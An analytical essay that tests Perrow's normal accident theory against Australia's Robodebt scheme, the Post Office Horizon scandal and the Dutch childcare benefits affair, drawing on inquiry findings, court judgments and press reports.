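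Ministers received a version of this warning in February 2015, when Human Services reported in a minute about the proposal that Social Services thought new legislation would be necessary. Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services, signed the minute on 20 February and agreed that the departments should work on the legislation. By 3 March, officials had drafted a Cabinet proposal in which they left out averaging, said no legislation was necessary and claimed that the way of assessing income would not change. A Cabinet committee approved it on 25 March. The government planned to review 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, and expected the package that contained the proposal to save $1.7 billion over five years.

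In pilots in 2015, only about 40 per cent of people contacted the department after it wrote to them. A full launch would therefore average most people's income by default. From September 2016 the department nevertheless sent 20,000 notifications a week, about the number of files it had previously reviewed in a year. By 27 January 2017 it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those subject to the online scheme.

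By then the press had reported many debts that were demonstrably wrong, and a young man's suicide. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community organisations, had written to the Minister for Human Services in December 2016 about the inaccuracy of averaging. Holmes thinks the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at the start of 2017. Instead, ministers attacked the scheme's critics in the media. Human Services did pause the online system that January, according to *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a report by the federal National Anti-Corruption Commission, which later investigated some of those involved. The department used the pause to work on practical problems and then resumed averaging.

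The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, also opened an inquiry in January 2017. Social Services obtained a new opinion from one of its in-house lawyers, which allowed averaging "as a last resort" but cited no statute or case. The department gave the Ombudsman this opinion but not the 2014 advice. When he pressed for anything from before 2015, senior officials handed over the 2014 advice and said Human Services had since changed the process so that people could correct the tax data. That was untrue, because the original plan already let them do so. In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that the scheme's rules accurately reflected the law, and for the next two years ministers and officials cited his report to defend it.

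A tribunal that heard benefit appeals was reaching the opposite conclusion. In *Transcript by The Hon Bill Shorten MP*, Shorten, a minister in the Labor government that set up the Royal Commission, dates its first decision questioning averaging to 2016. On 8 March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, issued the first of five such rulings. Human Services corrected each successful appellant's debt but "felt free to reject the reasoning", according to the Royal Commission, quoted in The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level. An appeal by either department would have made the issue public, but neither appealed.

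In mid-2018 another tribunal member, relying on an article by Carney, held that averaging was unlawful. This time Social Services asked a private law firm, Clayton Utz, for advice. In a draft that arrived in August 2018, the firm advised that the law did not permit the department to determine benefits by averaging tax data. Nobody asked the firm to finalise the draft, and the department did not act on it.

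Averaging continued for another fifteen months, until two women's challenges in the Federal Court forced the government to act. In the first case, Masterton, government lawyers warned Human Services in March 2019 that averaging had no statutory basis. The department recalculated Masterton's debt as zero in the hope of ending the case, but also agreed to consult the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser. He confirmed in September that averaged tax data alone could not establish a debt. On 19 November 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts from averaged data alone. It then settled the second case, Amato, with a court declaration that averaging could not establish a debt.

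A class action followed. In May 2020 the Solicitor-General advised that the government was bound to lose part of it, and the government then promised to refund or cancel every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. According to Holmes's overview, the government wrote off debts totalling $1.751 billion and repaid $746 million to about 381,000 people.

### What the two inquiries found

In her July 2023 report, Holmes found that many people had shown remarkably little interest in whether the scheme was legal, and that some had colluded dishonestly to conceal that it was not. In a separate chapter, she referred individuals to other bodies, including six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). That chapter stayed sealed for nearly two and a half years, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed*. The NACC at first declined to investigate. Its inspector then found that its head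 had mishandled a conflict of interest, and a retired High Court judge reversed the decision. Deputy Commissioner Kylie Kilgour took over the investigation and held private hearings with the six and 33 other witnesses. The NACC published her report in March 2026.

| Person | What Holmes found | What Kilgour concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Withnell, general manager, Human Services | Helped to word a Cabinet proposal that he knew left out averaging | Corrupt conduct: deliberately misled Social Services officials in 2015 by telling them that the scheme would not use averaging |
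| Serena Wilson, senior official, Social Services | Knowingly took part in misleading the Ombudsman in 2017 | Corrupt conduct: intentionally misled the Ombudsman, or tried to |
| Catherine Halbert, senior official, Social Services | Knowingly took part in misleading the Ombudsman in 2017 | No corrupt conduct |
| Annette Musolino, chief lawyer, Human Services | Dishonestly held back legal advice in 2017 and overstated the case for averaging in 2018 | No corrupt conduct |
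| Kathryn Campbell, head of Human Services | Took part in misleading Cabinet in 2015; in 2017 stopped a request for legal advice and a consultants' report to hide the illegality | No corrupt conduct |
| Scott Morrison, Minister for Social Services | Received a warning about the law; may have known that the proposal was misleading, or dishonestly failed to ask | No corrupt conduct |

Kilgour did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors. Key admissions they had made to her were inadmissible in a criminal court, and the remaining evidence was not strong enough.

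The two inquiries disagree about how new averaging was. Morrison had testified that officials told him averaging was an established practice when a person did not respond and there was no other evidence. Holmes found this testimony untrue. Kilgour heard evidence that staff had long averaged incomes as a last resort, after a compliance officer had searched for better information, and that the new scheme omitted the search. Holmes's overview also accepts that staff had used averaging in limited circumstances, often with the person's agreement, so the disagreement is narrower than it appears. Morrison (2026), in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, claims that Kilgour's findings show his evidence was not untrue. The findings support Morrison's claim that the practice existed, but Kilgour expressly left open whether anyone had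 told him about it before Cabinet's decision.

Holmes and Kilgour disagree more seriously about what officials believed. Holmes wrote that nobody closely involved could credibly have thought the proposal no longer needed new legislation. Kilgour found that some people did think so. Jason Ryman and Scott Britton, who helped develop the scheme, saw no difference in principle between the old averaging and the new. Kilgour points out that Holmes had accepted their evidence on this. Two Social Services officials who had initially thought legislation necessary changed their minds in March 2015, after Withnell misled them about averaging.

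Kilgour was also more sympathetic to Morrison. The scheme was one of 51 proposals in his portfolio's budget submission. Ministers on the Cabinet committee worked from short summaries, and the head of Social Services had certified that the proposal was in order. Kilgour concluded that Morrison had no reason to suspect it was misleading. Her explanation is plausible for March 2015, but it covers only why the warning did not reach Cabinet. Officials had received the warning and removed it from the document.

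The inquiries differed partly because they had different questions to answer. Kilgour had to decide whether six people had acted corruptly at particular moments in 2015, 2017 and 2018, and she agreed with many of Holmes's criticisms of "serious maladministration". She quoted Justice Murphy, who dealt with the class action in 2021. He said that ministers and senior officials should have known that averaging was unreliable, but that he had seen little evidence that they knew the scheme was unlawful. He thought that a "stuff-up" was usually a better explanation than a conspiracy. The difference matters little for Perrow's theory, because even an honest mistake is not a normal accident if ordinary care would have prevented it.

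### The five questions

Robodebt's false debts came from a process that was running as planned, not from an unintended breakdown. Officials probably did not set out to invent debts, and several believed that they were recovering real ones, but the system was designed to average income. The software also had faults. It sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, and it counted some earnings twice when an employer's name did not match in the two sets of records. Without these faults, the woman in the example would still have received a demand for about $6,400. The false debts therefore resemble the routine pollution that Perrow left out of his theory more than a reactor meltdown.

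Several things went wrong together. Employers gave vague dates, the department wrote to old addresses and deliberately left a phone number for the compliance staff off its letters, and former claimants could not find their payslips. Each made it more likely that averaging would go uncorrected. The double counting could also interact with averaging to produce a larger false debt than either would alone. But most of these effects followed one another in an obvious order. For example, a letter went to an old address, the person did not reply, and the system averaged their income. The pilots had already shown that most people would not reply. In Perrow's terms, averaging was a defective component with foreseeable consequences.

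*Algorithmic decision-making and system destructiveness* (Rinta-Kahila, Someh and colleagues, 2022) offers a more systemic explanation, using systems thinking, which looks for effects that feed back into their own causes, to model how Robodebt began, kept going and lost its legitimacy. The Royal Commission's evidence contains several such loops. Human Services had considerable input into the Ombudsman's 2017 report, then cited the report as proof that the scheme was lawful, which made the next complaint easier to dismiss. The department also corrected individual debts without appealing, which avoided a public ruling, so the next appellant had to start again. Another loop worked against the scheme, because the online system failed so badly that the department had to hire many temporary staff, and their cost reduced the savings that had justified automation.

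Perrow lists feedback loops among the features of complex systems, so this is a fair argument for applying his theory. The loops help explain why a bad rule lasted four years. But they do not amount to interactive complexity, because officials could see what was happening. They kept the tribunal loop going themselves by choosing not to appeal its decisions. Robodebt was a simple error that the department applied to hundreds of thousands of people and defended when they objected.

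Kilgour's account of early 2015 offers the best case that those in charge could not understand the harm at the time. Ryman and Britton, at Human Services, knew that the scheme would average incomes but thought this was lawful. Wilson, at Social Services, knew of her department's legal objections but believed for some time, after assurances from Human Services, that the scheme would not use averaging. Each department knew only half of what it needed to know. Similarly, before Three Mile Island, engineers elsewhere had already understood the fault. But Perrow blamed that on loose coupling between organisations, and a normal accident requires tight coupling. Deception also partly caused the gap in knowledge between the two departments, and a single written legal opinion would have closed it.

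Any misunderstanding among officials in 2015 became a weaker excuse each year. By January 2017 they had the Council's letter and thousands of complaints, and from August 2018 they also had a law firm's draft advice. It was the people receiving debt notices who could not understand the system. The warnings described the harm that followed, wrong debts calculated by an unlawful method, and they reached people who could have stopped it. Under the rule drawn from the 2008 crisis, such warnings count against calling a failure a normal accident once officials have overridden them.

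Human Services had ample slack to stop the programme, though a person facing a debt collector had much less. The department paused the online system in January 2017 without any disaster. Its successor, Services Australia, lists four versions of the scheme between 2015 and 2019, and the department could have dropped averaging at each relaunch. The compliance officers whom Robodebt removed had also provided slack, since they gave the department time to find out what a person had really earned. Automation therefore tightened the coupling between a discrepancy and a debt, but the department chose to remove the officers to save money and could have put them back.

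Robodebt's harm could probably have been prevented. Kilgour thinks it very likely that the scheme would not have gone ahead without new legislation, if at all, had officials obtained competent independent legal advice before taking it to Cabinet. Such advice was an inexpensive and familiar safeguard. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that any legal advice on whether a budget proposal needs new legislation accompany the proposal to Cabinet. The Prime Minister's department told Kilgour in February 2026 that the government had implemented this.

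Legal advice would not have protected people if Parliament had responded by making averaging lawful. The woman in the example would then have owed the $6,400, although she had reported her income correctly. Holmes thought that such a law, which would have had to change people's entitlements retrospectively, would certainly have met opposition in Parliament and among the public. If it had passed anyway, the harm would have come from a policy that Parliament had openly chosen, which is even further from a normal accident.

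## Horizon: complex software inside a slow prosecuting organisation

Robodebt's averaging was a simple rule, and it did what its designers intended. Horizon was a large system with faults that nobody intended, which makes it a better candidate for Perrow's theory. But helplines, auditors, investigators, lawyers and courts stood between a wrong figure on a screen and a prison sentence, and they had years to question the figure. The software and the organisation that relied on it are best treated as two systems, because the five questions have different answers for each.

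Subpostmasters ran Post Office branches under contract, as the Post Office's agents. Horizon began replacing their paper accounts in late 1999. The computer company ICL, later part of Fujitsu, had started the project as a way of paying welfare benefits by card. When that scheme collapsed, the Post Office took the project over for its branches. Horizon Online replaced the first version, Legacy Horizon, in 2010.

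More than 500 subpostmasters eventually sued. In *Bates & Ors v the Post Office Ltd* (2019), known as the Horizon Issues judgment, the High Court decided whether the software could have caused their shortfalls. The judge's *Technical Appendix to Judgment (No.6) “Horizon Issues”* (Fraser, 2019) examines 29 alleged bugs one by one. The Post Office's own expert accepted that there was strong evidence that 12 of them had done lasting damage to branch accounts. According to Henderson Chambers' *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation* (2020), the court found that Horizon was "not remotely robust" until 2010 and only "slightly more robust" for some years after.

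### Four bugs

Horizon kept a running record of how much cash and stock a branch should hold. At the end of each accounting period, staff counted what they had, and Horizon showed any difference as a shortfall or a surplus. For example, if a clerk moves £1,000 from one till to another, Horizon should subtract it from the first and add it to the second. If Horizon adds the money twice, its record for the second till is £1,000 too high, and the branch appears to have lost £1,000.

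Something like this happened on 14 September 2005 at the Callendar Square branch in Falkirk, Scotland. Each counter kept its own copy of the branch's transactions, and a program called Riposte, supplied by Escher, passed new entries between them. Sometimes Riposte failed to release a lock on the data, and a counter stopped receiving entries from the others. That afternoon a member of staff noticed that a colleague's transaction had not appeared, so she entered it again. Staff re-entered several bank deposits for the same reason, and transfers between tills were also duplicated. According to a report quoted in the judgment (copy published by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, 2026), the subpostmaster rang a Post Office helpline several times, and it told him to carry on with the accounts despite a warning on the screen, which left them £6,414.46 short.

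Fujitsu had come across similar faults as early as November 2000. By November 2005 its staff had recorded software as the cause, but they had no deadline for fixing it. Their workaround was that subpostmasters should not re-enter a transaction that had failed to appear. As far as Fraser could tell, nobody had told subpostmasters across the network that the bug existed. In January 2006 a loss of about £43,000 appeared at Callendar Square and then vanished, and technical support said it could find no problem. A month later Fujitsu's Anne Chambers wrote in an email that the fault had "been around for years and affects a number of sites most weeks". Fujitsu released a fix in March 2006, but Fraser concluded that related effects continued until 2010.

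Branch staff could not have worked out what was wrong. Riposte was a common-mode connection in Perrow's sense because every counter depended on it, and a single fault in it produced at least 13 different symptoms, from frozen screens to double transfers. But Fujitsu knew which component was defective and how it affected branch accounts, so by 2005 this was a component failure with familiar consequences.

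The 2010 receipts and payments mismatch was simpler. When a branch with a discrepancy closed its accounts, Horizon displayed a prompt to move the sum into "local suspense", a temporary holding account. If the subpostmaster pressed Cancel and then closed the period in the same session, Horizon set the discrepancy to zero on the branch's screen but kept it in the central accounts. The subpostmaster believed the accounts had balanced, while the Post Office's records showed a loss or a gain. Fujitsu's systems generated an error code that branches could not see.

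This bug hid existing discrepancies, so a subpostmaster could face a demand for money that the branch's own accounts did not show as missing. The problem began in May, one subpostmaster reported a discrepancy of £109 in September, and Fujitsu prepared a fix that autumn. This too was a component failure, because a single coding error produced the same result each time someone followed the same steps.

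The remaining two bugs are more interesting for Perrow's theory. The first, the suspense account bug, had three ordinary causes. Late in 2010 some branches deleted the records of tills that had held entries in local suspense. In July 2011 a change to the archiving rules left those old entries in a table that Horizon used to print branch statements. Horizon also reused the same accounting period numbers each year, so when the same period came round again, it treated the old entries as current. One branch appeared to lose £9,799.88 and another to gain £3,100.

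In the first year, the two branches with the largest errors reported them to the Post Office, which wrote the sums off without asking Fujitsu to investigate. The errors came back a year later. A branch's report reached Fujitsu on 25 February 2013, and Fujitsu found the root cause within three days.

The Dalmellington bug is named after a Scottish branch whose subpostmaster tried to send £8,000 in October 2015 to an outreach branch, a part-time service that the same subpostmaster runs in, for example, a van or village hall. Horizon recorded a transfer of £32,000. It had earlier logged the user out automatically, but the logout program had failed to close the login program, which left an unfinished task on an internal list. After the transfer, Horizon checked this list to see whether it had finished. Because the list was not empty, Horizon kept the same screen open with the Enter button still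 working. The subpostmaster pressed Enter three more times, and each press recorded another £8,000.

Fujitsu then searched its records and found 112 possible cases since 2010. The Post Office or the subpostmasters had already corrected 108 of them, but nobody had realised that they had a common cause. A duplicate caused by the bug looked the same as one caused by a careless user. The Post Office's expert said that the Post Office used its correction process for cash deliveries about 20,000 times a year, so some 20 extra cases a year would hardly have stood out.

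| Bug | Known extent | From first effects to main fix | Nearest category in Perrow's theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Callendar Square | at least 30 branches | 2000 to March 2006 | component failure |
| Receipts and payments mismatch | 62 branches | May to October 2010 | component failure |
| Suspense account | 14 branches | 2011 to October 2013 | unforeseen interaction, minor damage |
| Dalmellington | up to 112 cases | 2010 to January 2016 | unforeseen interaction, minor damage |

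The suspense account and Dalmellington bugs were examples of interactive complexity, because parts that worked acceptably on their own affected each other in a way that no designer had planned and no user could see. But the damage stayed within the accounts of individual branches while Horizon kept processing everyone else's transactions, so on Perrow's scale these were incidents, not accidents. Their effects were also reversible, because the Post Office could send a branch a "transaction correction" that put the figure right. Fraser found no evidence that any subpostmaster had ended up paying for the Dalmellington bug, because of these corrections.

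Horizon was very large, but it is less clear that it was unusually complex. Fujitsu once described it as Europe's largest non-military IT contract, and it handled about six million transactions a day. Yet its calculations were mostly addition and subtraction, and the Post Office's expert thought the system was probably no more complex than those of the big banks. The hard part was keeping thousands of separate machines in agreement despite crashes and failed connections. *What went wrong with Horizon*, an article on the computer security blog Bentham's Gaze, argues that it should have been obvious from the start that errors would be frequent, because even a tiny failure rate adds up over so many transactions. An error in just one of every ten million transactions would have meant around 200 errors a year. Whoever ran such a system needed a reliable way to tell its errors from its users' mistakes.

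### From a false figure to a debt

The Post Office put most of that burden on the subpostmaster. In December 2006 the High Court tried the Post Office's claim against a subpostmaster, Castleton, over shortfalls at his branch. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Claimant’s note of the trial before HHJ Havery* (2006) records that the court heard a subpostmaster was "obliged to make up losses" in any week and could keep any gains. In practice, a subpostmaster who disputed a shortfall had to persuade the Post Office that it was false.

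The subpostmaster at Callendar Square tried to do so and had better evidence than most. Technical support agreed that Horizon had had a "navigation problem" and said that the Post Office could hold the £6,414.46 in a suspense account. The Post Office team that ran the account was willing to consider the bank deposits once the bank had confirmed the duplicates. It refused to hold the £3,489.69 that came from transfers between two tills in the branch, because it would never receive an error notice for them. No such notice could exist, since no outside party could confirm the transfers. A Post Office employee took up the case and went back to technical support, which had closed the call because it had repaired the fault. Support referred the employee to the helpline, which promised to pass the matter to another team, but that team never followed it up.

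Other subpostmasters had to investigate for themselves. During a national outage in May 2016, a subpostmaster named Burke served a customer who withdrew £150, and Horizon then lost the transaction. According to the judgment, which Bentham's Gaze quotes, she identified the customer, went to his house and found that he still had the receipt. They went together to his bank, which had its own record of the transaction, and a cashier printed a statement showing the withdrawal.

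The Post Office also argued in court that the statement a branch submitted at the end of each period was legally a settled account, meaning that both sides had agreed the figures. Its staff had not treated the statements that way in 2010. That autumn ten people, including at least one from the Post Office's finance department, met to discuss the receipts and payments mismatch, which they then knew had affected about 40 branches and caused a total loss of about £20,000. They considered three options, according to a note of theirs that the High Court reproduced at length. Fujitsu could alter the branches' figures, the Post Office could recover or refund the money through its normal process, or it could write the losses off. The group recommended recovering or refunding the money through the normal process, even though the branches' own statements balanced.

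The note also listed the group's worries about the bug becoming widely known. Branches might lose confidence in Horizon and blame it for future discrepancies, and publicity might affect "ongoing legal cases where branches are disputing the integrity of Horizon Data". Nobody had told the affected branches. Fraser called the note "a most disturbing document". A witness for the Post Office suggested that staff had feared dishonest subpostmasters would exploit the bug, but according to the note, the group did not believe anyone was doing so intentionally.

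### From a debt to a conviction

A subpostmaster who could not pay and, to keep trading, declared that the cash was there could be charged with false accounting. The Post Office brought most of the criminal cases itself, as private prosecutions, without referring them to the police or the public prosecutor. *System glitch*, the Jolly Contrarian's essay on Horizon and Perrow's theory, describes these prosecutions as a cottage industry of investigators, managers, Fujitsu consultants and lawyers.

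The Post Office was therefore the alleged victim, the investigator and the prosecutor, and it had access through Fujitsu to evidence that the defendant could not see. A police officer or a public prosecutor might have asked whether the money had really gone missing. Combining these roles created another common-mode connection, an organisational one, because a single mistaken belief about Horizon could disable all the checks at once.

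The courts were a further check, but English law presumes that a computer was working properly unless somebody produces evidence that it was not. The presumption saves time when nobody seriously disputes that the computer worked. It helped the Post Office because the evidence against Horizon was mostly in Fujitsu's internal records of faults, and a defendant would have had to know what to ask for. Even in the group litigation, the Post Office at one stage argued that such records were irrelevant. Thimbleby and Thomas argue in *The Post Office Horizon Scandal* (2025) that legal factors make it hard to challenge even poor IT systems, and that this also prevents anyone from learning from the failures.

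There is a case for keeping some form of the presumption. A reader of Bentham's Gaze with experience as an expert witness pointed out that no feasible amount of testing finds every bug, and that society depends on electronic evidence. Courts could hardly use electronic records if any possible fault were enough to exclude them. But that argument supports a presumption that gives way once the other side raises a credible doubt and can inspect the fault records, not convicting someone on an unexplained shortfall alone. Horizon data was sometimes the only basis for a prosecution.

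The civil case against Castleton shows how little a court might learn about faults in Horizon. Chambers gave evidence at his trial in December 2006, ten months after she emailed about the Callendar Square fault, which affected several sites most weeks. The court's judgment described it as a problem at a single branch, and the Post Office's solicitors repeated that error in letters in 2016 and 2019.

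Horizon's records could also attribute transactions to the wrong person. Fujitsu staff could insert transactions into a branch's accounts remotely, and these looked as though the subpostmaster had made them. The Post Office publicly denied this for years. Fujitsu conceded it only during the group litigation, after a witness named Roll described doing it himself. Between 2009 and 2015, the relevant logs recorded when a privileged user had logged on or off, but not what the user had done while logged on.

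Yet the Post Office had ways of checking. In October 2012 its management data showed that a subpostmaster at Lepton had cancelled a customer's £76.09 phone bill payment. He paid the £76.09 but denied cancelling anything, and he hired a forensic accountant because he feared for his reputation. Gareth Jenkins of Fujitsu then checked the more detailed audit data and found that the subpostmaster was right. Investigators could have requested the same data before accusing anyone of theft, and the Post Office could have suspended prosecutions at any time while it examined the system. It had a public reason to do so from 2009, when the trade magazine Computer Weekly published the stories of seven subpostmasters.

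### What the public inquiry and the police have found so far

The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry began hearing evidence in 2022 under Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge. In July 2025 he published the first volume of his report, which covers compensation and the harm to those affected. City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system* reports that Williams found about 1,000 people had been prosecuted and only 50 to 60 of them were not convicted. Some 236 went to prison. The Post Office wrongly suspended thousands of others or ended their contracts. The report describes mental illness, addiction and 13 suicides among those affected.

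Williams also found that Fujitsu employees knew Horizon had bugs, and that people at the Post Office should have known. The Post Office nevertheless "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate", as quoted in The Independent's *First Post Office inquiry report stops short of attributing blame*. "Should have known" is a weaker finding than "knew", since some managers may have sincerely believed in Horizon because they had avoided finding out. Williams reserved his conclusions on individual responsibility for the rest of the report.

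That part had still not appeared in late 2026. Williams had said in July that it was some months away, and UA.News' *UK police focus on 15 suspects in Horizon case*, relaying a BBC story, gave early 2027 as the expected date. The hearings produced stronger evidence than the first volume. According to Computer Weekly's *Post Office scandal inquiry to publish first findings this summer*, they revealed that the Post Office introduced software it knew had bugs and got prosecution witnesses to change their statements, and that lawyers hid evidence because disclosing it would have made prosecutions unsafe.

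The police investigation is also unfinished. Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation* reports that in May 2026 the head of the investigation warned that files might reach prosecutors up to five years after the target of early 2028 unless his team grew from 111 investigators to 210. The government later provided another £8.5 million. Rowe's *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe* reports that the team had grown to 135 by the next update. Police were concentrating on 15 suspects, out of more than 50 people of interest, and had interviewed 12 of them under caution. Prosecutors had not yet received the files they will use to decide on charges.

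Compensation has moved faster. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals* puts payments to more than 14,000 claimants at about £1.73 billion by the end of September 2026.

### Gatekeepers with time to act

The Jolly Contrarian accepts that Horizon does not fit Perrow's theory as it stands. In a reactor, trouble spreads because nobody has time to stop it. The Jolly Contrarian argues that many gatekeepers around Horizon had years to intervene, and each had reasons not to. Fujitsu employees did not want to contradict their managers. The Post Office's in-house lawyers tried to process cases quickly and keep "troublemakers" away from senior executives. Outside lawyers presented their client's case as favourably as they could. Each saw only part of what was happening and took other people's silence as a sign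 that nothing was wrong.

The essay calls this "incentivised loose coupling" and proposes the name "system glitch" for the kind of failure it causes. It suggests that the slowness of the affair also helped to conceal it, and that somebody might have noticed if everything had happened in one weekend. Executives changed jobs before the consequences could affect them, and early convictions seemed to prove that Horizon was reliable, which made later complaints easier to dismiss.

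Much of this fits the evidence about the bugs. At Callendar Square, every team had a procedural reason to pass the problem to another. With the suspense account bug, the Post Office wrote off the first losses, which was fair to the branches but removed the only reason to look for the cause. Perrow's remark about Three Mile Island, that loose coupling muffles warnings, applies here too, because the corrections that made individual errors harmless also made their pattern harder to see.

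The essay, written before Williams reported, is less convincing when it claims that the outcome required no malice and that nobody privately believed they were prosecuting innocent people. The first claim may be right, since honest but incurious people could have produced many of these convictions by trusting Horizon and never asking for the audit data. But the essay offers no way of knowing what people privately believed, and one of its own footnotes quotes an outside law firm advising the Post Office to avoid disclosing certain guidelines "in a way that looks legitimate".

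The 2010 meeting is a more serious problem for the essay, whose argument depends on gatekeepers who had a limited view and saw no red flags. The people at that meeting knew that a bug had been confirmed, how many branches it had affected and that other branches were disputing Horizon's data in legal cases. They saw the connection and wrote it down. They may have wanted to protect a product they thought basically sound, and nothing suggests they wanted innocent people to be convicted. But their incentives did not stop them from noticing the danger and, if anything, gave them a reason to keep quiet about it.

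Any proof of malice will have to wait for Williams's final report and any trials. Whether Horizon was a normal accident in Perrow's sense does not depend on malice, because an overridden warning counts against that classification even if nobody acted in bad faith.

### The five questions for the software and for the Post Office

The bugs were unintended breakdowns, but they were small and did not interrupt Horizon's service. The Post Office brought the prosecutions deliberately. It presumably did not want to convict innocent people, but its investigators and lawyers were doing what it had asked, and the cases went through the courts in the normal way. Like Robodebt's debt notices, the wrongful convictions were the routine output of a process that was working as its managers expected.

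Several failures interacted in the Dalmellington and suspense account bugs, while the other two bugs involved a single defect each. Many failures also interacted in the organisation. A bug created a false figure, a helpline denied that there was a bug, the Post Office treated the figure as a debt, and a court trusted the computer. Each conviction then made the next complaint look like an excuse. This feedback loop is the best evidence of organisational complexity. However, most of the other steps followed in a predictable order, and a lawyer could have said in advance what would happen to a defendant who was denied the fault records.

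Neither the subpostmasters nor the courts that relied on Horizon could understand what it was doing. Fujitsu's engineers usually could once they looked. They missed the Dalmellington bug for five years, which is real incomprehension, but they understood the effects of the Callendar Square bug well before they fixed it. In the early 2000s a Post Office manager might reasonably have relied on Fujitsu's assurances. After the 2010 meeting, at least some Post Office staff knew that Horizon could corrupt a branch's accounts, but the Post Office went on prosecuting.

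Both systems had slack. Staff could correct a wrong entry weeks later, hold a disputed sum in suspense or write it off, and the Post Office could delay or drop a prosecution. The coupling was tight only for the subpostmaster, who had to cover a shortfall by the end of the accounting period and risked losing the branch and perhaps a home. The Post Office created that pressure by deciding who had to pay while a dispute was open, a decision the software did not require.

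Some bugs were unavoidable in a system of Horizon's size, however much effort went into it, and a few would come from interactions that no test covers. This is the one respect in which Perrow's pessimism fits the case well. Fujitsu could have fixed the known faults sooner and told branches about them, but others would have remained. The convictions were still avoidable. A commenter on the Bentham's Gaze article argues that Horizon might have been reliable enough if the Post Office had used it only to guide investigations and had required independent evidence of a crime before prosecuting. Under that rule, the software would still have produced false shortfalls, but the Post Office would have had to show that someone had taken the money.

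## The Dutch childcare benefits affair: many institutions, one harsh rule

Most of the harm in the Dutch childcare benefits affair came from a rule that the country's highest administrative court upheld for years. If a parent could not prove that she had paid her full share of childcare costs, the tax authority demanded back the whole year's benefit. Dutch judges could read this rule, whereas the British courts that convicted subpostmasters could not see Fujitsu's records of faults. Ministers, members of parliament and judges all helped to make or keep the rule. The affair therefore tests whether Perrow's theory can apply to a set of institutions when none of them alone fits it.

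### How a few hundred euros became a year's benefit

The Childcare Act of 2004 created a benefit for working parents with young children. It covered part of what a nursery or childminder charged, and parents paid the rest. The Belastingdienst, the Dutch tax authority, ran the scheme. Parents estimated their income and childcare costs, and the tax authority paid them monthly advances based on those estimates and settled the account after the year ended. A parent who had earned more than she expected repaid the difference.

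The tax authority treated the parent's own contribution much more strictly. A parent who could not show that she had paid all of it lost her right to any benefit for the year.

Suppose a mother's childcare costs €12,000 a year and the benefit covers 80 per cent. She receives €9,600 in advances and has to pay the other €2,400 herself. When the tax authority checks her file, she can prove that she paid €2,100 of her share, but she paid the remaining €300 in cash and has lost the receipt.

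| | Strict rule | Proportional rule |
|---|---|---|
| Costs she can prove | €11,700 | €11,700 |
| Benefit she is entitled to | €0 | 80% of €11,700 = €9,360 |
| Advances she received | €9,600 | €9,600 |
| Amount she must repay | €9,600 | €240 |

The strict rule makes her debt forty times larger. If her records have the same gap three years in a row, she owes €28,800. If the tax authority decides she committed fraud, it can add a fine of up to 100 per cent.

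Requiring parents to contribute made sense, because a parent who pays part of the bill has a reason to check that the childminder is charging for real hours of care. This justifies checking that parents have paid, but it doesn't explain why a parent who had paid most of her share should lose the whole benefit.

Robodebt's averaging produced debts that people did not owe, and a competent legal opinion would probably have stopped it. The Dutch calculation was correct under the law as the highest court then read it, so such an opinion might well have confirmed that the mother owed €9,600.

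### One file, from selection to the courts

The mother in the example is hypothetical, but following her file shows how the process worked for parents who went through all of it.

Her file could come up for checking in several ways. Staff might suspect her childminding agency of fraud and examine all its customers, or a risk-scoring model that counted a second nationality as a risk might flag her. Another part of the tax authority might have recorded a suspicion about her in a shared database. She could then end up on a monitoring list of people suspected of fraud or gross negligence. People spent an average of 4.8 years on this list, according to Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe in *Unsafe Social Welfare Systems*.

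Tax authority staff could stop a mother's benefit advances before establishing that she had done anything wrong. If her childminder charged €1,000 a month and she could not pay it without the benefit, she lost the childcare and perhaps her job. In 2017 the National Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the Dutch government, published a report on 232 families whom the tax authority had treated with disproportionate harshness.

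She then had to send in contracts, invoices and bank statements, and the missing €300 led to the demand for €9,600. Parents who could not pay such a sum at once could normally ask for a payment plan based on what the household could afford. But the tax authority refused such plans to anyone whose debt it attributed to "intent or gross negligence". It could also withhold her other benefits, such as those for rent and health insurance, to pay off the debt. If that was not enough, it could seize part of her wages.

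She could lodge an objection with the tax authority and, if that failed, go to court. Some objections took years, during which the tax authority made it difficult for parents to claim childcare benefit again. Even if a local judge ruled in her favour, the tax authority could appeal to the Council of State, which consistently overturned lenient rulings.

| Step | Who or what decided | How long it took |
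|---|---|---|
| Monthly advance | software, using the parent's estimates | paid every month |
| Selection for checking | software or staff | 4.8 years on the monitoring list, on average |
| Stopping the advances | staff | immediate, sometimes without a warning letter |
| Full demand | the strict rule, which officials believed left them no choice | after the year had ended, sometimes for several years at once |
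| Label, offsetting and collection | staff chose the label; the rest was routine | often years |
| Objection and appeal | officials, then judges | sometimes several years |

Software therefore caused much less of the damage here than in Robodebt. It helped to choose whose file to check, but an official usually took the steps that ruined people, or at least had the chance to question those steps.

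The harm also spread beyond the benefits system. An official committee concluded in 2025 that the affair had played a large part in many decisions to take children into care, according to EenVandaag's *Kinderen toeslagenaffaire willen onderzoek naar hun uithuisplaatsing*. Debt put families under severe stress, and youth services often judged that the children would be better off elsewhere. The story gives an estimate of almost 5,000 children, while EenVandaag's earlier *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* gives a figure of just over 3,500 since 2005. Both report that only about 5 per cent have returned. One couple's two daughters came home recently after more than ten years in foster care.

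### What Parliament found

In November 2020 a committee of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, questioned ministers and officials in public. In its December report the committee concluded that "fundamental principles of the rule of law have been violated" and blamed all three branches of government.

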